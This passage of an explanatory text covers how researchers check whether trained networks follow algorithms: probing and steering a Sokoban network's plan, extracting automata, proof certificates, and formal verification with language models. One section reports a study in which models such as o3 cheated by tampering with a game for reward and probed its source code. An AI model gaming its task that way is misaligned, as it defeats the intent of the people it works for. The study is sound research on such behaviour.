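Poor predictions do not prove that the network uses a different method. Saldyt and Kambhampati note that a network may track which nodes it has reached even if the decoder cannot convert that information into the expected form. For Bellman–Ford, the standard design also has no natural place to store running distances, so the network may leave part of the calculation to the layers that produce the answer. The comparison of information flow provides separate evidence of unfaithfulness, but it also uses one implementation as its reference. A network that differs from that implementation could be using another sound method, and its accuracy on new graphs is better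 evidence of whether it works.

### Predicting the Sokoban network's moves from its internal state

Researchers can test an interpretation of a trace by examining the network's internal state, as Zaremba and colleagues did when they compared the states of their Reverse controllers. The Sokoban network is a good candidate for this test because its pacing suggested that it used the extra time to plan.

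Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same design. Its three layers each keep 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers wanted to know whether these numbers contained the network's future moves, so they recorded complete games and labelled each square with what happened there later. One label gave the direction in which the player would next push a box off the square, or "never" if that didn't happen again. Another gave the direction from which the player would next enter the square.

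They then trained linear probes to predict the labels. A linear probe is a very simple classifier. For each possible label *k*, it multiplies the square's numbers *g* by a list of weights *w*ₖ, adds up the results and chooses the label with the highest total:

*score*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*

A probe this simple can't do much planning. Probes given the network's internal state predicted the labels far better than probes given only the board, so the network must have computed much of this information itself. When Bush and colleagues kept the player still for the first five steps of a level, the predictions kept improving, as they should if the network was refining a plan.

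A network can contain information that it never uses. To find out whether this network used its apparent plan, Bush and colleagues changed the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, and the network normally took the short one. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the internal state at squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the network used this information to choose its moves, it should have taken the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights.

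| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Same, random control | Box takes the long route | Same, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls succeeded surprisingly often in some cases, and their results varied widely between sets of random weights. But the trained probes did much better in every layer, which is strong evidence that the network's moves depend on the information the probes detected.

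Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on their own network and found that a probe can predict the network's plan well without being a reliable way to change it. Their probe for the player's future direction had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 72.3 per cent, but using it to change the plan produced the intended move 7.1 per cent of the time. For the direction of the boxes, the figures were 86.4 and 43.7 per cent. Some failures were reasonable, because the network tended not to push a box where it would get stuck. When the researchers counted a test as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the success rate for boxes rose to 77.8 per cent.

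The low figure for the player's direction doesn't necessarily contradict the success of Bush and colleagues, because the two tests used different kinds of levels. Bush and colleagues used levels with two clear routes for the player, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary levels, where the planned box moves largely determine where the player has to go. Taufeeque and colleagues could also steer the player by changing its predicted direction in a simple level with two equally good routes.

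Both groups concluded that the network represents a plan and acts on it. They were less certain about how it finds the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as considering many plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They saw the network change its plan, but found no sign that it held several plans at once or assigned a value to each, so they thought there was very little evidence of search. Bush and colleagues saw partial paths growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, sometimes several at a time, and thought this strongly resembled a search from both ends. They based this mainly on looking at examples.

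### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* went further by examining the parameters of the network that Taufeeque and colleagues had trained. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each of which holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected every channel and found that 59 were "path channels", which record planned movements. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

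To check these labels, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recalculate the channels from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

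The network builds its plan in these channels using small grids of weights, called kernels, which it applies in the same way at every square:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the player mark the first few squares of possible paths.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen the paths. If "box right" is active on one square, they activate it on the next square to the right, and similar kernels work backward from the target. Others add turns.
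3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels pass these back along a path, which removes sections that lead nowhere.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good paths. Normally one path soon became inactive, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions suppressed each other. After they strengthened the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 grid, even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 grids. Four other networks trained from different starting points had the same kinds of kernel.

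This account explains why the network usually takes the shorter of two paths. Paths grow by only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the other. The path channels don't record a path's length. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network take the longer path. An inspector who saw only the moves might wrongly suppose that the network measures both paths and compares them.

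Whether this process counts as search depends on the definition. The network develops alternative paths, abandons those that fail and chooses between competitors, which is more than Taufeeque and colleagues could establish from the probes. But it chooses through local competition between pieces of a path, without calculating a separate value for each complete plan. The description is also incomplete, because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels, and erasing the non-path channels still did some damage.

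### Branching the runs of closed models

Companies that sell access to their most capable models usually keep the parameters secret and often show only a summary of the reasoning trace. An outside researcher can't use probes on such a model but can restart a run from any point and see what happens. Gerson and Aditya tried this in a two-week project on why models cheat.

The researchers asked models to play noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board, with four in a row needed to win. A model gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or loss. It could buy hints or cheat by tampering with the game, and it played a practice game first. The opponent was too strong for the models to beat without hints or cheating. Among the runs in which a model either took a hint or cheated, the researchers measured the share in which it took a hint, so 1 means it always took the hint and 0 means it always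 cheated.

To measure the effect of one action, they took a finished run and restarted it 20 times just after that action, then 20 times just before it. In the second set, the model chose the action again and might do something else. If *x* is the prompt, *A*₀ to *A*ᵢ are the actions so far and *m* is the measured outcome, the effect of action *A*ᵢ is

E[*m* | *x*, *A*₀, …, *A*ᵢ] − E[*m* | *x*, *A*₀, …, *A*ᵢ₋₁],

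where E is the average over the restarted runs. Everything up to the action is identical in both sets, so a difference larger than chance must be due to the action or to the reasoning that came with it.

For OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, an early decision had the most effect on whether it cheated or took a hint. In some runs o3 tried to read the game engine's source code and then became more likely to cheat. The attempt always failed with an error message, so the contents of the code can't have caused the cheating. In other runs o3 went straight to the practice game and became more likely to take a hint. In one of these, the share of hints rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8 over a few actions.

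With 20 runs at each point, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is only about twice its standard error, and with many actions in a run, one may show a large effect by chance. But all four runs that Gerson and Aditya examined showed the same pattern, so the evidence is stronger than that single comparison suggests, and they call it moderate. The method revealed no clear pattern for GPT-5. In one of its runs, the most influential actions were ordinary ones, such as starting the practice game.

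The method also compares an action only with what the model would otherwise have done. If a model almost always takes the same action at a certain point, restarting just before that point will nearly always produce the action again, so the measured effect will be close to zero even if the action is essential. To detect that the action matters, a researcher has to force a different one.

Branching can locate an important decision without explaining it. Gerson and Aditya treated each action and the reasoning before it as one unit, so they couldn't tell whether trying to read the code made o3 more likely to cheat or whether a thought just beforehand led to both. The summary of o3's reasoning at that point mentioned wanting to avoid hints to maximise its score. This is a plausible cause, but they didn't test it.

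In an experiment that varied the price of a hint, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro bought fewer hints and cheated more as the price rose. This suggests that the models weighed costs and benefits, but it doesn't show what calculation they used.

### What behaviour alone can reveal

The online post *Can we learn much by studying the behaviour of RL policies?* suggests that researchers could infer a trained system's preferences from its choices, as economists do with people. This would show whether the system acts as if it follows a certain decision theory, but not whether it follows that theory internally. According to the post, such studies would therefore probably be much easier than examining a network's internals, but much less useful.

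*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with behaviour, citing the lesson from neuroscience that neural activity alone is often not enough to explain what a brain is computing. The agents in the study had to find food and water and avoid predators in a large landscape while seeing only a small part of it. They first explored in widening loops, then began returning directly to food patches they had found earlier. The usual graphs of reward during training did not show this change of strategy. The researchers also decoded the agents' past and future positions from their internal states to find out what the agents remembered.

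The work on Sokoban supports this combination. Researchers discovered the pacing by watching the network play. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect the pacing, its F1 score was only 31.0 per cent, against 12.8 per cent for a probe that always answered yes. Someone who had relied on probes might have missed the habit. But Bush and colleagues point out that a network could show planning-like behaviour for reasons other than planning, and only the work on the Sokoban network's internal state showed that it was following a plan.

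An inspector can also learn more by experimenting than by only watching. Déletang and colleagues give six examples of questions that observation alone could not answer. In one, two agents both found a reward in a maze about 99 per cent of the time, but the type of floor always matched the reward's position, so watching could not show whether an agent was following the floor or the reward. When the researchers moved the reward independently of the floor, one agent still found it 99.6 per cent of the time and the other only about half the time. They needed no access to either agent's internals. The same approach would expose the playback controller that imitates bubble sort.

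An inspector who could run such experiments on every possible sequence of observations could, in principle, establish procedural agreement without looking inside the controller. But the controller may do a lot of computation between actions. A Sokoban network that compares complete plans could, in theory, make the same move in every position as one in which pieces of paths compete, and no behavioural experiment would distinguish the two networks.

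That difference matters even to someone who only wants to predict the moves, because in practice nobody can test every position, and knowing the mechanism helps an inspector choose which ones to try. For the Sokoban network, a sensible place to start would be levels where a longer path could connect to its target before a shorter one.

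## Moving from inspected traces to proof

Nobody can run a controller on every possible input, but a finite check can still cover them all if every run, however long, consists of situations from a finite list and the controller's behaviour in each situation depends only on that situation. This is why checking 200 combinations of digits and carry was enough for a column-by-column adder known to have only two internal states. With a trained network, the hard part is showing that its internal state holds nothing else that matters, such as a count of the columns so far.

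### Erasing the controller's memory

Cai, Shin and Song (2017) solved this problem in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* by resetting the internal state at regular points. They used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, an existing design whose controller is a recurrent network that can call named subprograms. At each call, the system saves the caller's internal state, starts the subprogram with a state of zero, and restores the caller's state when the subprogram returns.

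For addition, the controller works on a grid whose four rows hold the two numbers, the carries and the answer. It reads one cell in each row at a time. The subprogram ADD1 adds the digits in the current column and records any carry, and LSHIFT moves one column to the left. In the original version, the main program, ADD, repeated these two calls in a loop. ADD's internal state lasted across all the columns, so its behaviour could come to depend on how many there were.

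Cai and colleagues changed the training traces so that ADD deals with one column and then calls itself to deal with the rest, a technique known as recursion. On 109 + 101, the calls are:

| Call of ADD | Digits in the column | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | none | 0 | none (ADD stops) | – |

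Each call starts with a blank internal state and takes a limited number of steps, and the controller reads only the current column and the next one. Two calls are therefore identical if those columns have the same contents, even if one is the third call in a short sum and the other is the three-thousandth in a long one. If the network behaves correctly for every possible pair of neighbouring columns, it behaves correctly in every call.

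It follows by induction that the whole sum is right. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ be the digits in column *k*, *c*ₖ the carry into it and *s*ₖ the digit written. A correct call ensures that

*a*ₖ + *b*ₖ + *c*ₖ = *s*ₖ + 10*c*ₖ₊₁.

The claim is that after *k* calls, the digits written so far and the latest carry add up to the sum of the first *k* columns:

Σ *s*ⱼ10ʲ + *c*ₖ10ᵏ = Σ (*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)10ʲ,

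where both sums run over *j* < *k*. Before the first call, both sides are zero. If the claim holds after *k* calls, adding (*a*ₖ + *b*ₖ)10ᵏ to both sides and applying the column equation gives the same claim for *k* + 1. It therefore holds for numbers of any length.

### What the finite check has to cover

To turn this argument into a check, Cai and colleagues define *V* as the set of all input sequences the controller can receive within a single call. They then have to show that the network's next step matches the reference program's for every sequence in *V*. To do this, they run the network on a verification set, a collection of problems that together produce every sequence in *V*.

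| Task | Training traces | Verification set |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, with numbers of up to three digits | 20,181 sums |
| Topological sort | 6, from graphs with five or seven nodes | 73 graphs |
| Bubble sort | 3, from lists of six or seven items | One list of ten items |
| Quicksort | 4, from lists of five items | One list of ten items |

(A topological sort puts the nodes of a graph in an order in which every one-way link points forward.)

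A simple count agrees with the figure for addition. If there is another column to the left, there are 100 pairs of digits in the current column, two possible carries and 100 pairs of digits in the next column, which makes 20,000 cases. In the leftmost column, neither digit can be zero unless both numbers have only one digit. This gives 81 pairs with two possible carries, plus 19 single-digit sums that include a zero, for a total of 181 cases.

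One list is enough for each sorting program because the controller receives only a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether one item is larger than another. Sorting the list 8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7 takes the quicksort controller through every sequence in *V*. An inspector who didn't know what information the controller could receive and store would learn very little from the same run.

Recursion greatly improved sorting in tests. Cai and colleagues trained three versions of an earlier bubble-sort controller on lists of two items. The version without recursion sorted only 6.7 per cent of three-item lists, and a version with one of the three necessary recursive calls sorted 23 per cent. The fully recursive version sorted every test list, up to 90 items long. For addition, the versions with and without recursion both succeeded at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits, so the tests did not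 distinguish them, although only the recursive version came with a proof.

The proof depends on *V* being complete. Cai and colleagues worked out what *V* should contain by reasoning about the reference program, and if they had missed a sequence, the network could fail on it. Their set for addition also assumes that both numbers have the same length and no leading zeros, though they say a larger set could remove these restrictions. The method becomes impractical when the controller's observations are too varied to list, as with images of handwritten digits. Even a small change in the interface can make *V* too hard to work out, as happened with an earlier quicksort controller that did just as well in tests but had extra functions and observations.

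The method also needs detailed supervision. The training traces include every subprogram call, its arguments and the point at which it returns. The researchers wrote the recursion into these traces, so the network did not have to discover it.

### Extracting a small automaton

Papazov and colleagues used less supervision. Their training traces contain only the symbol read, the symbol written and the move at each step. They supply no subprograms and never reset the controller's internal state. The most successful runs gave these results:

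| Task | Training traces | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines takes 50,070,010 steps, and the decimal controller got every step right. But passing tests on long random numbers did not always mean that a controller was sound. In one experiment, nine binary adders trained on different schedules all passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but only five also passed with repeated digits.

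The training traces could not have ruled out a wrong procedure either. Papazov and colleagues constructed a faulty binary adder with 14 states that counts the digits of the first number and stops at the fourth. Its trace is correct for all 196 pairs of binary numbers with up to three digits each. Some of the trained networks were large enough to represent this adder, yet most of those passed the long tests. Training evidently tends to favour procedures that keep working on longer numbers, but the researchers don't know why or how reliably.

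Nor could they check every internal state of a network. The binary adder in the table has only 11 internal numbers of 32 bits each, but this allows about 2³⁵² combinations. They therefore extracted a small automaton from each network:

1. Run the network on sample inputs and record its internal states.
2. Group states that are closer together than a chosen distance.
3. If states in one group respond to the same symbol with the same action but lead to different groups, merge those groups.
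4. If states in one group respond to the same symbol with different actions, halve the distance and start again.
5. Merge any groups that behave identically from then on.

For binary addition, 100 sample runs produced an automaton with 22 states. The hand-designed controller that supplied the training traces has only 11, but automata with different numbers of states can take the same actions.

The researchers also used a variant of the network whose parameters are probabilities of moving between states and choosing actions. They trained it further, which pushed these probabilities towards 0 or 1, and then kept only the most probable choice in each case. This produced a 17-state automaton for binary addition.

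### Matching the expert step by step

The expert adds two binary numbers by using the first as a running total. It erases the last remaining digit of the second number, takes it to the matching column of the total and adds it there. For 101 + 11, or 5 + 3, the total goes from 101 to 110 and then to 1000, which is 8. If *A* is the first number and *b*ⱼ are the digits of the second, the total after *k* rounds is

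*C*ₖ = *A* + Σ *b*ⱼ2ʲ,

with the sum over *j* < *k*. Once the expert has used all the digits, the total is the correct answer.

To show that the extracted automaton takes the same actions, Papazov and colleagues divide the expert's run into 27 phases, such as looking for the plus sign or passing on a carry. Each phase pairs a state of the expert with one or more states of the automaton. When the head reaches the last remaining digit of the second number, for example, the expert is in state 3 and the 22-state automaton is in state 7:

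| Digit read | Action of both | Expert's next state | Automaton's next state | Next phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Erase it and move down | 4 | 12 | Take a 0 to the total |
| 1 | Erase it and move down | 5 | 8 | Take a 1 to the total |

Fifty checks of this type cover every phase and every symbol that can occur in it. The expert and the automaton begin in matching states on identical grids, so they read the same symbol. The relevant check ensures that they then take the same action and enter matching states again, so the grids stay identical. By induction, their traces are the same for numbers of any length. The researchers also had to prove that no valid sum leads to a situation missing from the list. They did this by tracking the positions of the total, the remaining digits and the column marker.

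They produced eight of these proofs, which they call certificates:

| Task | States, by grouping | Checks | States, from probabilities | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 22 | 50 | 17 | 52 |
| Decimal addition | 52 | 266 | – | – |
| Binary multiplication | 61 | 130 | 52 | 201 |
| Decimal multiplication | 182 | 1,509 | – | – |
| Universal interpreter | 44 | 160 | 28 | 162 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them. A computer program verifies the individual transitions, while the induction arguments are in ordinary mathematical prose.

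In the most ambitious case, the universal interpreter, the grid contains a description of a Turing machine and that machine's input, and the controller has to simulate the machine. A network with 4,335 parameters learned to do this from 75 traces of five programs, on inputs of up to five symbols. It then passed tests with 500-symbol inputs on those five programs and on five new ones, including programs that reverse or copy a string. The longest run took more than 15 million steps.

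The certificates prove that both extracted interpreters correctly simulate every Turing machine that uses blanks, 0s and 1s, on every nonempty binary input. If the machine has a fault or never stops, a correct interpreter reproduces that too. Working out the proof also revealed that the interpreter extracted by grouping has no action for a blank at the start of a run, so its certificate has to exclude empty inputs.

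### Whether the network matches its automaton

The certificates apply to the extracted automata. To extend them to the networks, Papazov and colleagues need a further assumption for each extraction method.

For automata extracted by grouping, the assumption is that no further run of the network would change the result. For binary addition, the automaton did not change after the fourth of the 100 sample runs. By the sampling formula, 96 runs without a change rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only changes that would appear in more than about 3 per cent of such runs. The sampled numbers also had at most ten digits, so the runs provide no direct evidence about longer numbers.

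For the networks based on probabilities, they assume that the internal state always stays close to a single state of the automaton. Let ε be the largest deviation from that state, ρ the largest rounding error in an action's score, and μ the smallest lead that the right action has over any other. The network always chooses the right action if

μ > ε + 2ρ.

After the extra training, the arithmetic controllers' largest probability in each set of alternatives was within about 0.00000012 of 1. But if deviations of that size added up over 50 million steps, they would reach about 6, and μ can't be greater than 1. The deviations may well not accumulate like this, but the measurement doesn't rule it out.

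Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by resetting the internal state, so small deviations cannot build up from one call to the next. Their guarantee applies to the trained network itself, but it requires the extra supervision.

### Proving the result instead of the procedure

Both methods certify that a system follows a procedure the researchers already had. Papazov and colleagues allow different internal states but require identical actions, while Cai and colleagues also require the same subprogram calls. An unexpected correct solution would fail either check. Right-first would fail at its first action if bubble sort were the reference, and so would many of the controllers that outperformed their teacher.

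The alternative is to prove that the output meets the specification, whatever steps produced it. For sorting, the specification has two conditions: the output must be in order, and it must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Consider this program:

*While some item is larger than an item further to the right, choose any such pair and swap them.*

The first half of the proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop begins and after each repetition. Here the invariant is that the list contains exactly the original items. This is true at the start, and a swap can't change it. The loop stops only when no item is larger than one to its right, so the list is then in order. Therefore, if the program stops, its output meets both conditions.

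The second half shows that the program must stop, because each swap lowers the number of pairs of items in the wrong order by at least one. Swapping a larger item *x* with a smaller item *y* to its right corrects that pair. An item between them that is smaller than *y* or larger than *x* is in the wrong order with exactly one of them both before and after the swap. Any other item between them is in the wrong order with at least one of them before the swap and with neither afterwards. Items outside the stretch from *x* to *y* make no difference. A list of *n* items has at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, so the program can make at most that many swaps.

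For the list 4 2 3 1, the count starts at 5. Swapping only neighbours takes five swaps:

4 2 3 1 → 2 4 3 1 → 2 3 4 1 → 2 3 1 4 → 2 1 3 4 → 1 2 3 4

Swapping the 4 and the 1 sorts the list in one step and lowers the count from 5 to 0. The proof covers both routes because it doesn't depend on which pair the program chooses, so it applies to bubble sort, right-first and any other strategy of this type.

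Much of this argument carries over to the learned sorters in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*. Their interface lets them change the list only by swapping items, so the invariant always holds. The environment ends a run as soon as the list is in order, so the proof only has to show that every run reaches that point. A controller might move its pointers forever without swapping anything, or swap the same two items back and forth. A controller that sometimes swaps a pair already in order may still be correct, but the proof then needs some other quantity that always decreases.

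A designer could also guarantee the result without analysing the network. The interface could refuse to swap any pair that is already in order, and an ordinary sorting program could take over if the network went too long without a successful swap. The combined system would sort every list even if the network never swapped anything, so the guarantee would not show whether the network had learned to sort.

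### What machine-checked proof makes practical

Proofs like the one for sorting become much harder when an algorithm has nested loops and complicated data. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to do most of the work on such proofs. Dafny is a programming language in which a program comes with a contract stating what the input must satisfy and what the output will then satisfy. The programmer also supplies loop invariants and quantities that decrease, and software checks the whole proof.

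The researchers obtained machine-checked proofs for 37 complex algorithms, many within hours or a few days. One of the algorithms, the Hopcroft–Tarjan test, checks whether a graph stays connected when any two nodes are removed.

Claude drafts the contract, and a person reviews it before the software locks it. The lock also covers the definitions the contract uses, because changing one could weaken the contract without altering its text. Before attempting a proof, Claude tests each proposed invariant on program states from random runs. Recorded runs are still useful here, because a single state that violates an invariant saves the effort of trying to prove it.

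These are ordinary programs, not neural networks. A developer who needs a guarantee may therefore find it easier to have a language model write a program and prove it correct than to prove anything about a network trained to do the same job.

Real software adds the problem of deciding what to prove. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. The model solved 95.1 per cent of the problems with a correct formal specification and 85.0 per cent without one. Part of this gain may have come from the specifications supplying requirements that the original descriptions left out, a fault that OpenAI's audit found to be common. The researchers did, however, screen the specifications for hints about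 the fix. When the model wrote its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56 per cent of its specifications passed the researchers' audit.

The usual fault was that the specification covered only part of the required behaviour. If a specification for sorting required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. One of the real problems concerned a plotting program that cut off part of a histogram. The formal specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each side. Without the requirement about the sides, a program could satisfy the specification by drawing an enormous box.

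Ma and colleagues look for such gaps by checking that the original faulty code fails the specification, and that the correct code also fails when small errors are deliberately added. They acknowledge that no proof can establish that a formal specification matches what someone meant in ordinary language. The shop that wanted its orders sorted by customer could prove both sorting conditions and still lose the order of arrival, unless someone had added that as a third condition.
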